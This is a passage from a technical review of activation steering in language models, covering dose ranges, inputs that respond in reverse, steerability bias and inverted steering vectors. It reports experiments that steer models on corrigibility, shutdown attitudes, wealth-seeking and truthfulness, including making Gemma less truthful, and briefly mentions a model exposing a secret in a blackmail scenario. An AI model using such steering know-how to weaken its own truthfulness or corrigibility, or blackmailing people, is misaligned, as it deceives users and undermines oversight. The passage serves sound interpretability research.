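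Much of the recovery is probably a reaction to the text already written. An unsteered model that had to continue an off-topic opening corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, so steering made corrections less likely. However, the text already written didn't explain all of the recovery. The steered model stayed on topic better after correcting itself than after an on-topic opening of the same length that the researchers had supplied.

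The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that recovery could eventually make steering useless. If models get better at overcoming weak steering while strong steering still ruins their output, the range of strengths that work will shrink and may disappear. Its author had Claude run a small test that tried to steer Gemma 3 models into calling a caracara an owl (it is a falcon). The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so no dose worked on them.

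Braun and colleagues found instead that larger models were easier to control and kept their quality at doses that badly damaged smaller ones. The difference may come from what was being steered. A summary of an article can be more or less cheerful and still be acceptable, but a model that knows what a caracara is has to override that knowledge to call it an owl. The post's author suggests that larger models may store facts more redundantly, which would make those facts harder to override even if the models can't detect steering.

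The caracara test also used a crude vector, the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. Bas and Novak's results suggest that vectors from so little data damage the text at lower doses. Commenters on the post recommended steering more layers and using better methods. Three smaller Gemma models showed the same trend on two more questions, but that is still too little evidence for a general forecast.

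Recovery with an explicit restart occurs in only 3.8% of responses, too few to change the average or most steering curves much. The full recovery rate could be higher, because McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit corrections and would have missed a model that returned to the topic without saying so. When they told Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic, successful recoveries rose to 14.8%, so a prompt that encourages self-monitoring could raise the dose needed for a lasting effect.

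### Setting the range before judging the curve

Whether a curve is monotonic depends on where it stops. Cut at its peak, every inverted U becomes a steady rise. Researchers usually limit the range by looking for damage, but they do it in different ways:

- *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) kept α between −0.4 and 0.4 because answers outside that range turned into gibberish.
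- *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) discarded any setting at which the model completed fewer than 80% of its tasks.
- *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) left out settings that worsened perplexity by more than 50%, and reported a monotonic relationship among the rest.

These limits are reasonable, since few people want to steer a model into gibberish, but they mean the result shows only that the personality sliders were monotonic up to a certain loss of quality. If the perplexity was measured on the steered text, the filter may also have removed fluent but unexpected answers and kept repetitive ones, as the surprise condition did in Qwen.

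Choosing the dose limits after seeing the curve makes the result much weaker. If the responses to ten doses are pure noise, the chance that all ten rise in order is about 1 in 3.6 million, but the chance that at least four neighbouring responses do is about 23%. An experimenter who may pick any stretch of four could therefore report a perfect monotonic response from noise almost a quarter of the time. Real steering curves are smoother than noise, so a rising stretch is even easier to find.

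A safer procedure separates the choice of range from the test:

1. Choose a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the concept, and write down the lowest acceptable value.
2. Steer one set of prompts at increasing doses and record only the quality. Find the highest acceptable dose separately for adding and subtracting.
3. Fix several doses within those limits, then measure the concept on a different set of prompts.
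4. Plot the doses outside the limits as well, clearly marked, but leave them out of the verdict.

The limits need to be set again for each model and layer, and the quality measure needs to be chosen carefully. Task completion would be a bad measure for a refusal vector, because a model that refuses has not completed the task even if its answer is clear. For summaries, fluency isn't enough, because the models invented facts before they lost fluency. Excluding whole doses is also better than excluding individual bad answers. At α = 5 in the emergent misalignment study, excluding bad answers would leave an average over four responses, and Pinto's false shift in OLMo came from a curve fitted to a dose with only two responses.

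Very strict limits confine the test to small doses, where almost any vector gives a monotonic curve. The range has to include doses at which the concept direction's effect clearly exceeds that of random vectors. If the text breaks down before the dose gets that high, the test can't show whether the response is monotonic.

The quality threshold is partly arbitrary, so it helps to check whether the conclusion holds under a stricter or looser one. A curve that is monotonic with a cut-off of 80% task completion but reverses with one of 75% needs a more cautious description than a curve that rises under both.

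A coherence check would probably not have removed the decline in blackmail under the "angry" vector, because the messages exposing the secret to the whole company were fluent, and the dose of +0.1 would have stayed in the range. To handle such a case, the experimenter would have to decide in advance whether exposing the secret counts as part of the response being measured.

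## Inputs that respond in the opposite direction

Most steering curves are averages over many inputs, and an average can rise smoothly while many of the inputs fall. Suppose a vector changes the logit difference by +1 per unit of α on 60 inputs and by −0.5 on the other 40:

| α | 60 inputs | 40 inputs | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.6 |

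The average has a slope of 0.4, an R² of 1 and a Spearman correlation of 1, just as it would if all 100 inputs had a slope of 0.4. But the mixed case is much worse for someone trying to make a model more honest, because steering makes the model less honest on 40% of the questions. Researchers call an input with a negative slope anti-steerable.

### Reversals in 40 datasets

Tan and colleagues were the first to study how steering affects individual inputs. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's beliefs, personality and attitudes to topics such as being shut down. For each set, they built a difference-of-means vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer and tested the vector on the rest. They used their usual seven multipliers to steer Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and fitted a separate slope for each question.

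Slopes varied widely within every dataset and included negative values. In several datasets, nearly half the questions were anti-steerable.

A useless vector, such as one that only makes the model more likely to answer "A", would make about half of inputs anti-steerable, so a share near half doesn't show that those inputs respond strongly in the opposite direction. If slopes follow a bell curve, the share below zero depends only on their mean divided by their standard deviation. A ratio of 0 makes half of them negative, 0.43 makes a third negative, and 1.9 makes about 3% negative. A large anti-steerable share can therefore occur without a special group of reversed inputs, if the vector's average effect is small compared with how much the effect varies.

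The shape of the distribution of slopes helps to tell these cases apart. The slopes formed a single cluster around the median in datasets that were easy to steer, such as one on accepting a neutral change of goals. They often formed two clusters in datasets that were hard to steer, such as one on preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones, and one cluster was sometimes below zero. Two clusters suggest that some property of the questions divides them into two groups.

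Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the worst datasets and found the same layer for almost all of them, so steering at the wrong layer doesn't explain the poor results. Datasets that were hard to steer in Llama also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen, with a Spearman correlation of 0.77. The variance of the slopes within a dataset was less strongly correlated between the two models, at 0.47. The poor results therefore seem to depend partly on the questions and partly on the model.

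### Steerability bias

The questions also differ in how they present the target answer. In the persona datasets, each question offers "Yes" and "No", and either can be option A or option B. Tan and colleagues found that the slope often depended heavily on which letter and which word stood for the target behaviour. They call this steerability bias. "Yes" answers were generally easier to steer towards than "No" answers. The easier letter varied by dataset. It was B in the dataset on neutral goal changes and A in one on self-awareness.

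A simple additive model shows how this creates reversals. Suppose a vector promotes the behaviour with a slope of 0.5, but also favours "Yes" by 0.7 and the letter A by 0.4:

| Target answer | Slope |
|---|---|
| (A) Yes | 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.6 |
| (B) Yes | 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.8 |
| (A) No | 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.2 |
| (B) No | 0.5 − 0.7 − 0.4 = −0.6 |

If the four formats are equally common, the average slope is 0.5, which is the effect on the behaviour alone. A quarter of the questions are still anti-steerable, but not because of their content.

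The bias appeared even though the training data were balanced, with each letter and word standing for the target behaviour equally often. Balancing removes the answer format from the vector only if the format contributes equally strongly in both halves of the data. Suppose questions with "Yes" as the target contribute 3 units towards "Yes", while those with "No" as the target contribute only 2 units towards "No". The average then contains (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 units towards "Yes". Such an imbalance is one possible cause of the bias. Later layers could also process the same vector differently depending on the options in the prompt.

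Steerability bias differs from the better-known tendency of language models to prefer a particular option. A model that always prefers A has a higher logit difference when the target is A, but its slope doesn't necessarily change. Correcting for this baseline preference therefore doesn't remove steerability bias.

The answer format explained much of the variance in slopes in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. In the additive example, the differences between the four formats have a variance of 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. If the variance among questions with the same format were also 0.65, the format would explain half the total variance. The other half could come from the questions' content, their wording or some other unidentified bias.

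A fairly simple way to separate the two parts is to ask every question twice, with the options swapped, and average the two slopes. In the example, "(A) Yes" and "(B) Yes" average 1.2, which removes the effect of the letter. Rewriting the statement so that the target answer becomes "No" gives an average of −0.2, and the mean of all four versions is 0.5. A question whose four-version average is still negative is a much better candidate for a real reversal.

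### Disagreement among the training examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations used to build the vector. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and compared each question's logit difference at α = 1 with its unsteered value, rather than fitting a slope. The logit difference moved the wrong way for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

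Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a fuller analysis and tests two predictors of reliable steering. For each training question, the difference vector Δ is the activation with the target answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector v is the average of these differences. One predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between v and the individual difference vectors.

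The lengths of the vectors show roughly how much agreement there was. Each difference has a component of length ‖Δ‖ cos θ along v, where θ is the angle between them, and these components average to the length of v itself:

‖v‖ = average of ‖Δ‖ cos θ

If the differences have similar lengths, the average cosine is therefore about ‖v‖ divided by the average ‖Δ‖. Even in the most steerable datasets, the differences were about twice as long as v, so the average cosine was about 0.5 and a typical training example pointed about 60 degrees away from the steering vector. In the least steerable datasets, they were more than four times as long, which implies an average cosine below 0.25. Some of the angle between the differences and v must come from the answer letters, because each difference contrasts "A" with "B" as well as one behaviour with another. The thesis treats steerability bias as one case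 of this wider disagreement among training examples.

The other predictor is how well v separates the two groups of activations. After projecting them onto v, Braun calculates

d′ = gap between the two group means / typical standard deviation within a group

If the means are at −1 and 1, the groups barely overlap when the standard deviation is 0.5 (d′ = 4) and overlap heavily when it is 2 (d′ = 1).

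Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, with statistically significant Spearman correlations. Dose partly explains the link with effect size, because training differences that agree cancel less and leave a longer v, so α = 1 adds more to the activations. The link with the anti-steerable share is better evidence, because a longer vector makes a linear response larger but doesn't change its sign.

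Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer models and 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two groups. They correlated each predictor with the slope of the average steering curve for every combination of dataset and layer:

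| Predictor | Pearson correlation in each model | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity (how few random dimensions suffice to separate the groups) | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension (how many independent ways the differences vary) | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

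Pooled over all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with the slope at 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance. The length of v again affects both quantities, which probably inflates the correlation. The results concern average slopes, so they help someone choose a dataset or layer but don't identify which questions will respond in the opposite direction.

To find out what the predictors measure, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from one known concept direction plus a random selection of other, overlapping directions. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of other directions active at once, and almost none with how much the directions overlapped. This supports the idea that poor separation is a sign of a poorly recovered direction. However,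 the artificial setup assumes that a single true direction exists, and some behaviours in a real model may not have one.

More training data would probably not help much. In most of the thesis's datasets, vectors built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors built from 500 pairs. The averages were stable, so the problem is what the researchers averaged.

### The same input with a different vector

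Another experiment in the thesis bears on whether reversal is a property of the input. Braun built seven vectors for each behaviour from different kinds of training prompt. Some prompts ended with the answer filled in, some began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some included five worked examples, and others combined these. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

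All seven kinds of vector worked about equally well on average, and between 29% and 43% of questions moved the wrong way. Datasets that were easy to steer with one kind of vector were usually easy to steer with the others. The effects on individual questions agreed much less across vectors, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative. A question that one vector steered backwards could respond normally to another vector for the same behaviour. "Anti-steerable" therefore describes a combination of an input and a vector, and doesn't necessarily mean that the input resists the concept itself.

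The experiment also weakens the case that disagreement causes reversals. Adding instructions or worked examples made the training differences agree more but did not make steering more reliable. A likely reason is that the differences agreed partly because every positive prompt began with the same instruction. Agreement may predict reliability only when it comes from the behaviour rather than from shared wording. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and suggests that one coherent direction for the behaviour in the model could produce both agreement and reliable steering.

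### A separate axis for each input

Gao and colleagues propose a different explanation in their paper on the Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis. They argue that some unpredictability would remain even with a perfectly estimated vector. A space with d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of them must overlap. Adding one concept then also adds or removes some of the others.

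The hypothesis describes steering in three parts:

1. Each input has its own axis. This is the direction from its current activation to an activation that would produce fluent text expressing the concept.
2. A steering vector built from many inputs rarely points exactly along that axis. The part along the axis pushes the output towards the concept, and the rest pushes it sideways.
3. The sideways part can help or hinder. It helps if the target concept contributes more to it than all the other concepts combined. Otherwise it delays or suppresses the target concept.

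The possible sideways directions surround the axis like the cross-section of a cylinder. Gao and colleagues call the helpful regions "sensitive sectors". According to the hypothesis, the input's axis can be used to estimate the size of the sideways push, but not whether the push will help.

Different mixtures of concepts can give the same vector. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 0.8) could be the third concept alone, or 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. The vector alone doesn't show which mixture produced it, and the same sideways push might help with one mixture and hinder with the other.

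Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. For each prompt, they estimated the axis by comparing the prompt's activation with the activation of a version that asked for the concept. They also recorded the steering strength at which the concept first appeared in the output. If the axis determined the response, prompts with similar axes should need similar strengths. The correlation between the similarity of two prompts' axes and the difference in their strengths was −0.034, which was not statistically significant.

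This null result fits the hypothesis but isn't strong evidence for it, because the correlation would also be close to zero if the strength at which a concept first appears is a noisy measure. Measuring each prompt again with slightly different wording would show how much of the variation is stable.

In another test, they gradually removed the sideways part of the steering vector. The concept then appeared only at higher strengths, and the text stayed coherent for longer. The hypothesis predicts both changes, but they could also result from a lower dose, because removing part of the vector shortens it. If a vector lies 60 degrees from an input's axis, removing all of its sideways part halves its length. Restoring the original length after each removal would separate the two explanations.

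The most direct evidence shows a real reversal, although with vectors optimised for one prompt at a time. In the example given, moving along the axis made the target text steadily more likely when combined with one sideways push, and less likely overall when combined with another. The tests on 100 concepts measured how early a concept appeared, so they can't distinguish a prompt that responds in reverse from one that responds late.

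The hypothesis is compatible with Braun's findings. Agreement in the training data could predict how often a vector fails, while overlap between concepts makes it hard to predict which inputs it fails on.

### Reversed and resistant inputs

A reversed input moves away from the concept as α rises, while a resistant input barely moves at ordinary doses but may respond to a much larger one. Raising the dose could therefore help with a resistant input, but it would move a reversed one further from the concept.

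*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) uses "anti-steerable" for inputs it describes as resistant. Its method chooses a steering strength for each prompt, usually around 3 or 4. The paper reports that about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift at standard strengths, but that a strength of 8 almost always changed the logit difference. At that strength, the output was often incoherent or off-topic.

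The shift at a strength of 8 doesn't prove that these prompts respond to the concept, because damage alone can move a logit difference towards zero. A convincing response would have to go past zero, or exceed the effect of a random vector of the same length.

Becker and colleagues report the share of prompts that moved in the intended direction by any amount and the share that moved by at least 0.2. Prompts that moved in the intended direction by less than 0.2 are resistant. Across ten datasets, an average of 74% of prompts moved in the intended direction. About a quarter did not, and some of these may have moved in the opposite direction rather than not moving at all.

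Even that average is inflated, because it uses the best of several vectors for each dataset. For at least nine of the ten datasets, the best vector came from a different behaviour. For the general self-awareness dataset, for instance, the best vector was for accepting more helpful goals, although the two behaviours' vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.42. When the vector came from the same dataset as the questions, the average was only 57%. The vectors may be changing the answers for reasons largely unrelated to the behaviours they are named after.

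A better test for a single input would measure its slope at small doses of both signs, then follow the curve upwards until the text breaks down:

| Behaviour of the curve | Classification |
|---|---|
| Falls at small doses and keeps falling | Reversed |
| Flat at small doses, rises while the text is still coherent | Resistant |
| Flat until the text breaks down | No usable response |
| Falls at small doses, then rises while the text is still coherent | Reversed at small doses only |

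### Other reasons for a negative slope

Noise can produce negative slopes when the response is a rating of generated text. Suppose every input truly gains 0.2 points per unit of α, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A slope fitted to the seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5 then has a standard error of 1/√7, or about 0.38. Roughly 30% of the inputs would falsely appear anti-steerable. Generating several answers at each dose would reduce the error.

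Regression to the mean can also make an input appear to respond in the opposite direction. Inputs that get an unusually high score by luck tend to score lower the next time, even if nothing has changed. For example, an input with a true rating of 50 might happen to score 60 without steering. If steering adds 5 points, the expected steered rating is 55, so the input appears to drop by 5. This matters most when experimenters select inputs for their high unsteered scores or measure change from a single unsteered answer. Fitting a slope to doses spaced evenly around zero avoids the second problem, because the unsteered score doesn't affect the slope.

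Neither explanation fits the multiple-choice results well, because the researchers read the logits directly, and the same prompt with the same vector gives practically the same logits every time. So the model's response really does vary between questions, even if the cause is trivial, such as the letter of the answer.

Ceilings have a more limited effect. If the target answer already has a probability of 0.99, steering can raise it by at most 0.01 but could lower it by much more. A ceiling alone only flattens the curve. The curve falls only if there is some other disturbance, but near a ceiling nearly any disturbance will lower it. Logit differences have no fixed upper limit, so this mainly affects probabilities and ratings.

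Damage can imitate regression to the mean without any random error, because it lowers high logit differences and raises low ones. Whether a damaged input counts as anti-steerable depends on the definition:

| α | Reversed input | Damaged input |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7 | 5 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **Slope** | −1 | 0 |
| **Change from α = 0 to α = 1** | −1 | −1 |

The slope that Tan and colleagues used distinguishes the two inputs, but both count as anti-steerable in Braun's thesis, which compares α = 0 with α = 1. Both studies used moderate doses, so damage is unlikely to explain why a third of all questions were anti-steerable, but it could add to the count.

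### Reporting the curve for each input

The simplest improvement is to publish the distribution of slopes next to the average, which requires no extra model runs because the average already comes from the individual responses. A histogram would show whether the slopes form one broad cluster that crosses zero or two distinct groups. Plotting each slope against the unsteered score would reveal ceilings and damage, since both mainly lower the slopes of inputs that start high.

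A few additional runs would show whether the reversals are stable. One can split the training examples in half, build a vector from each half, and correlate the two vectors' slopes across the same test inputs. If the correlation is high, the same inputs reverse each time and what they have in common is worth investigating, whereas a low correlation means the reversals come from chance differences in the training examples. Testing random vectors of the same norm on the same inputs would show how large the negative slopes are when a vector has nothing to do with the concept.

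Individual curves also help experimenters interpret an average slope near zero, which could mean that the vector does nothing or that it has strong effects that cancel out. If the effects cancel out, the vector may have captured the wrong property, such as the answer's letter, or the dataset may combine several behaviours that the model represents separately. Tan and colleagues suggest that combined behaviours may be why some datasets seemed impossible to steer. If the reversed inputs outweigh the rest, the average slope is negative and the direction is an inverted steering vector.

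## Directions that detect a concept but suppress it when added

Adding a direction whose readings rise with a concept can make a model express that concept more, as it did across a set of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other results show that adding such a direction can also fail to have this effect, and can even reduce the model's expression of the concept on average.

### Readings and preferences in Claude

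In the preference test that Hong later repeated, Claude tended to choose activities with high "blissful" readings and reject those with high "hostile" readings. To test steering, Sofroniew and colleagues added an emotion vector, at a strength of 0.5 times the residual norm, to the words describing half of the 64 activities and repeated the comparisons. They measured preference with Elo, the rating system used in chess.

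Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the more strongly a vector's readings correlated with preference, the more steering with it raised the scores (r = 0.85).

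Most of the pattern across the 35 vectors comes from how pleasant each emotion is, so they are not 35 independent tests. Pleasantness ratings correlated at 0.76 with how well a vector's readings tracked preference. The dose was also high. When the model described defrauding elderly people under "blissful" steering, it called the activity "delightful and heartwarming" at a strength of 0.3 and no longer mentioned fraud at 0.5. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model losing track of the activity.

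The correlation between readings and preference was about the same throughout the model, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. An experimenter who chose a layer by its readings alone could easily have picked one where steering had little effect.

The pattern may not hold in later models either. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) cites a later Anthropic system card in which emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated more with the emotions' intensity (0.35 to 0.43) than with their pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22).

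### The same test in Llama

Hong repeated the steering step on Llama 3.1 8B, where the readings had closely matched Claude's. But the correlation between a vector's link with preference and its steering effect was −0.96, and only three of the 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction.

The effects were tiny, however, with "content" lowering scores by 4.6 points and "hostile" raising them by 0.7. Hong attributes their size to Llama's narrower range of scores, which he puts at 690 points, compared with 2,500 for Claude. But the 690 points is the range of category averages, while Claude's 2,500 is the range across single activities. Llama's single activities span roughly 1,200 points, about half of Claude's range, and a twofold difference in range cannot explain effects some 50 times smaller.

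The choice of layer is a more likely cause. Hong steered only layer 21 of 32, whereas the original experiment steered a range of middle layers. In *Stories in Space*, the effect of steering towards happiness faded within a few layers when only one layer was steered, but lasted to the output when a range of layers was steered.

Hong attributes the reversal to positive emotions raising the scores of helpful activities but lowering those of unsafe and unpleasant ones by more. An earlier run without the unsafe and misaligned categories supports this, since "grateful" raised the average score by 0.5 there and lowered it by 4.5 in the full test. Twelve of the 32 steered activities in the full test came from the negative categories. If the scores of the other 20 did not fall, those 12 must have fallen by at least 12 points on average. On this account, the vectors widened the gap between good and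 bad activities rather than reversing preferences in general.

### Inverted steering vectors

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) report a clearer reversal in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. They steered individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. Each attention layer contains many heads, which separately gather information from other tokens and add their results to the stream. For each head, they computed a difference of means from its outputs, then steered by adding multiples of that difference to those outputs.

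An inverted steering vector has to meet three conditions:

1. It detects the concept. Texts with the concept project further along it, with an AUROC above a chosen threshold.
2. It has a large reversed effect. This is the highest average concept score at any α of zero or below, minus the lowest at any α of zero or above.
3. The effect is roughly monotonic. The Spearman correlation between α and the average score is strongly negative.

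The last two apply only to doses at which the output is still usable. Both are necessary, as two invented curves show:

| α | Inverted vector | Vector that raises the score either way |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| −10 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Reversed effect** | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Spearman correlation** | −1 | 0 |

The rank correlation excludes the second vector, which has a sizeable reversed effect by this formula only because the formula omits the rise on the positive side.

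Torop and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring rewards now to larger ones later), refusal and truthfulness. They steered every attention head with an AUROC above 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness, at 42 non-zero strengths from −200 to 200, and measured the response on multiple-choice questions. They excluded any strength at which the model gave more invalid answers than it did without steering, or chose the same option more than 80% of the time.

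A second test used new questions to remeasure 90 vectors. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, it included the three inverted vectors with the largest effects and three regular ones for comparison. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, so it detected the concept almost perfectly. Yet the model became less wealth-seeking with every increase in α (Spearman correlation −1), and the multiple-choice score changed by 0.5 over the usable range.

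They also found four examples in free text, where a language model scored the answers. Those vectors came from written answers rather than option letters, so a preference for particular letters cannot explain these examples.

The total of 45 inverted vectors doesn't measure how common they are, because it results from keeping three per combination. If detecting a concept were unrelated to which way a head pushes the output, about half of the vectors would still have a negative slope, and because these models have hundreds of heads, the three largest effects could be substantial. Comparing the share of good detectors that have a negative slope with the same share for random vectors in the same heads would show how much detection reveals about the slope's sign.

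### A reversed average

Steering has the opposite of the intended effect on anti-steerable inputs, but the average across inputs usually still moves the right way. With an inverted vector, the average itself falls as α rises. Braun and colleagues linked anti-steerable inputs to vectors that separate the two groups poorly, whereas inverted vectors separate them well.

Changing the sign of an inverted vector gives a vector that works on average. If only 40% of inputs respond in reverse, changing the sign doesn't help, because the other 60% then respond in reverse.

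Torop and colleagues describe the inverted effect as consistent across inputs, but they define it using only averages, which could hide inputs that respond normally. Slopes for individual questions would show how consistent the effect is.

### The representation response

To find inverted vectors without generating text, Torop and colleagues looked at what steering one head does to later heads. The steered head's own projection rises automatically, but later heads have their own concept vectors, and nothing guarantees that their projections will rise too. The measurement has five steps:

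1. Run a set of questions through the model and record each later head's dot product with its own concept vector at the last token, before the model answers.
2. Add αv to the chosen head and record the dot products again.
3. Average the change over the questions and divide it by the standard deviation of the unsteered values. This puts heads with different scales on the same footing.
4. Repeat for several values of α and fit a straight line. Its slope is the representation response for that pair of heads.
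5. Average the slopes over all later heads that detect the concept well. Torop and colleagues call this the spoof score, because steering a head mimics, or "spoofs", the presence of the concept there.

Suppose three later heads respond as follows, in standard deviations:

| α | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Slope** | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

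The spoof score is −0.03. On balance, adding the vector moves the later heads towards the activations they have when the concept is absent, so the method predicts that the vector is inverted.

Among the 90 vectors, the score separated inverted from regular ones with an AUROC of 0.91. Classifying a vector as inverted whenever its score was negative gave 81% accuracy, or about 17 errors. The AUROC was higher, at 0.99, among the 36 clearer cases, where the effect multiplied by the absolute value of the rank correlation was at least 0.6.

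Measuring the spoof score took 2 to 4 seconds per dose, while generating answers to the corrigibility questions took 93 to 170 seconds. Scoring multiple-choice answers directly also took 2 to 4 seconds, so the spoof score saves time only when no suitable multiple-choice questions exist. Otherwise, an experimenter can measure the steering effect itself just as quickly.

### What flipping the signs achieved

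Inverted vectors are a particular problem for inference-time intervention, a 2023 method that steers the attention heads with the best detection accuracy. The method adds every head's vector with the same sign, so any inverted vector counteracts the others. Torop and colleagues' only change was to reverse the sign for heads with a negative spoof score.

They tried to promote and to suppress each of the five concepts in each of the three models, which makes 30 experiments. The flips improved the result in 27, by 0.9% to 138%. All three failures were in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

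| Method | Aim: more truthful | Aim: less truthful |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Same sign for all heads | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Signs flipped by spoof score | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Using the same sign for all heads to try to make Gemma less truthful made it slightly more truthful. Given the 412 test questions and the spread of the scores, the rise from 0.71 to 0.82 is well beyond sampling noise, but the smallest gains probably are not.

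If the 138% gain for corrigibility in Gemma is a rise in the average score, the original method scored at most 1.68, because answers were scored from 1 to 4. That is below the unsteered model's 1.75, so much of the gain would come from correcting a method that was failing.

Torop and colleagues used separate questions to choose the best number of heads and steering strength for each method. In six of the 30 experiments, the original method did best at a strength of 0.25, the weakest option, which suggests that stronger steering did not help or made things worse. With the flips, the best strength was never 0.25.

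### Why a detector might suppress its concept

Torop and colleagues do not identify a cause of inversion, and they treat the response in later heads as a correlate "rather than its explanation". Their method rules out some simple causes. The vector always points from texts without the concept to texts with it, so its sign is not arbitrary, as it can be with principal component analysis. Errors by a judge of generated text cannot explain the multiple-choice results or the spoof scores.

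Another possibility is that the best direction for detection contains parts that only cancel noise. Suppose two entries of an activation have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, both when the concept is present and when it is absent. The concept raises the first entry by 1 and the second by 0.5. The best linear detector is then proportional to (0.55, −0.40), because subtracting the second entry removes noise that the two share. If the output depended only on the second entry, adding this detector would suppress the concept, while adding the difference of means, (1, 0.5), would promote it. Torop and colleagues used differences of means, so noise cancellation cannot explain why their vectors are inverted.

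Later heads might also compensate for the steering. Language models do this when researchers remove a head, though *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later parts of Pythia-1B made up for only some of the loss. Partial compensation shrinks an effect but cannot reverse it. If steering adds 1 to a logit difference and later heads subtract 0.7, the difference still rises by 0.3. To reverse the effect at every dose, later heads would always have to subtract more than steering adds.

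The head itself may normally push against the concept. Suppose three heads all detect a concept, and that on texts with the concept they change the logit difference by the following amounts:

| Head | Normal contribution | Contribution with the third sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| First | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Second | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Third | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| **Total** | +1.8 | +3.4 |

The model expresses the concept because the first two heads outweigh the third. If responses are roughly linear, adding the third head's difference of means reproduces that head's normal contribution, lowering the logit difference by 0.8. The vector would then count as inverted even though nothing unusual is happening in the model. This would also explain why flips help, because steering all three heads raises the logit difference by 1.8, or by 3.4 if the third head's vector is flipped.

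*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes heads that work this way in GPT-2 Small. These "negative heads" lower the logits of words that other parts of the model are already promoting. When the researchers removed heads that promote the right name in a sentence, two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. So the two explanations overlap, because a later head that compensates may itself be a suppressor.

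In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal in three models while holding every head's attention pattern fixed. Steering lost only 8.83% of its performance, so it acted mainly through the content that heads pass on. This makes a steady reversal easier to understand, because with attention fixed, a head passes on the added content through a fixed linear map, which can reverse a signal as steadily as it can preserve one.

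A suppressing head and excessive compensation would both lower the readings in later heads, so the spoof score cannot be used to tell them apart. One could do so by adding the vector while holding all later layers' outputs at their unsteered values. If the concept still became less likely, the head itself would be responsible, whereas an increase would mean that the later layers caused the reversal.

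### Choosing directions by detection accuracy

Detection accuracy poorly predicts both the strength and the sign of steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions between the difference of means and a detector that corrects for noise, using the residual stream of three models. They adjusted every dose to have the same side effect on unrelated text.

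The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. In 59 of 60 cases in a sweep over layers, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best detector was. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, so how much steering effect is lost by choosing a direction for detection depends on the concept.

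Detection may also fail to predict which individual inputs will respond to steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied failures in medical language models and found no correlation between how confidently a probe detected a problem in a case and the effect of steering on that case (r = −0.002).

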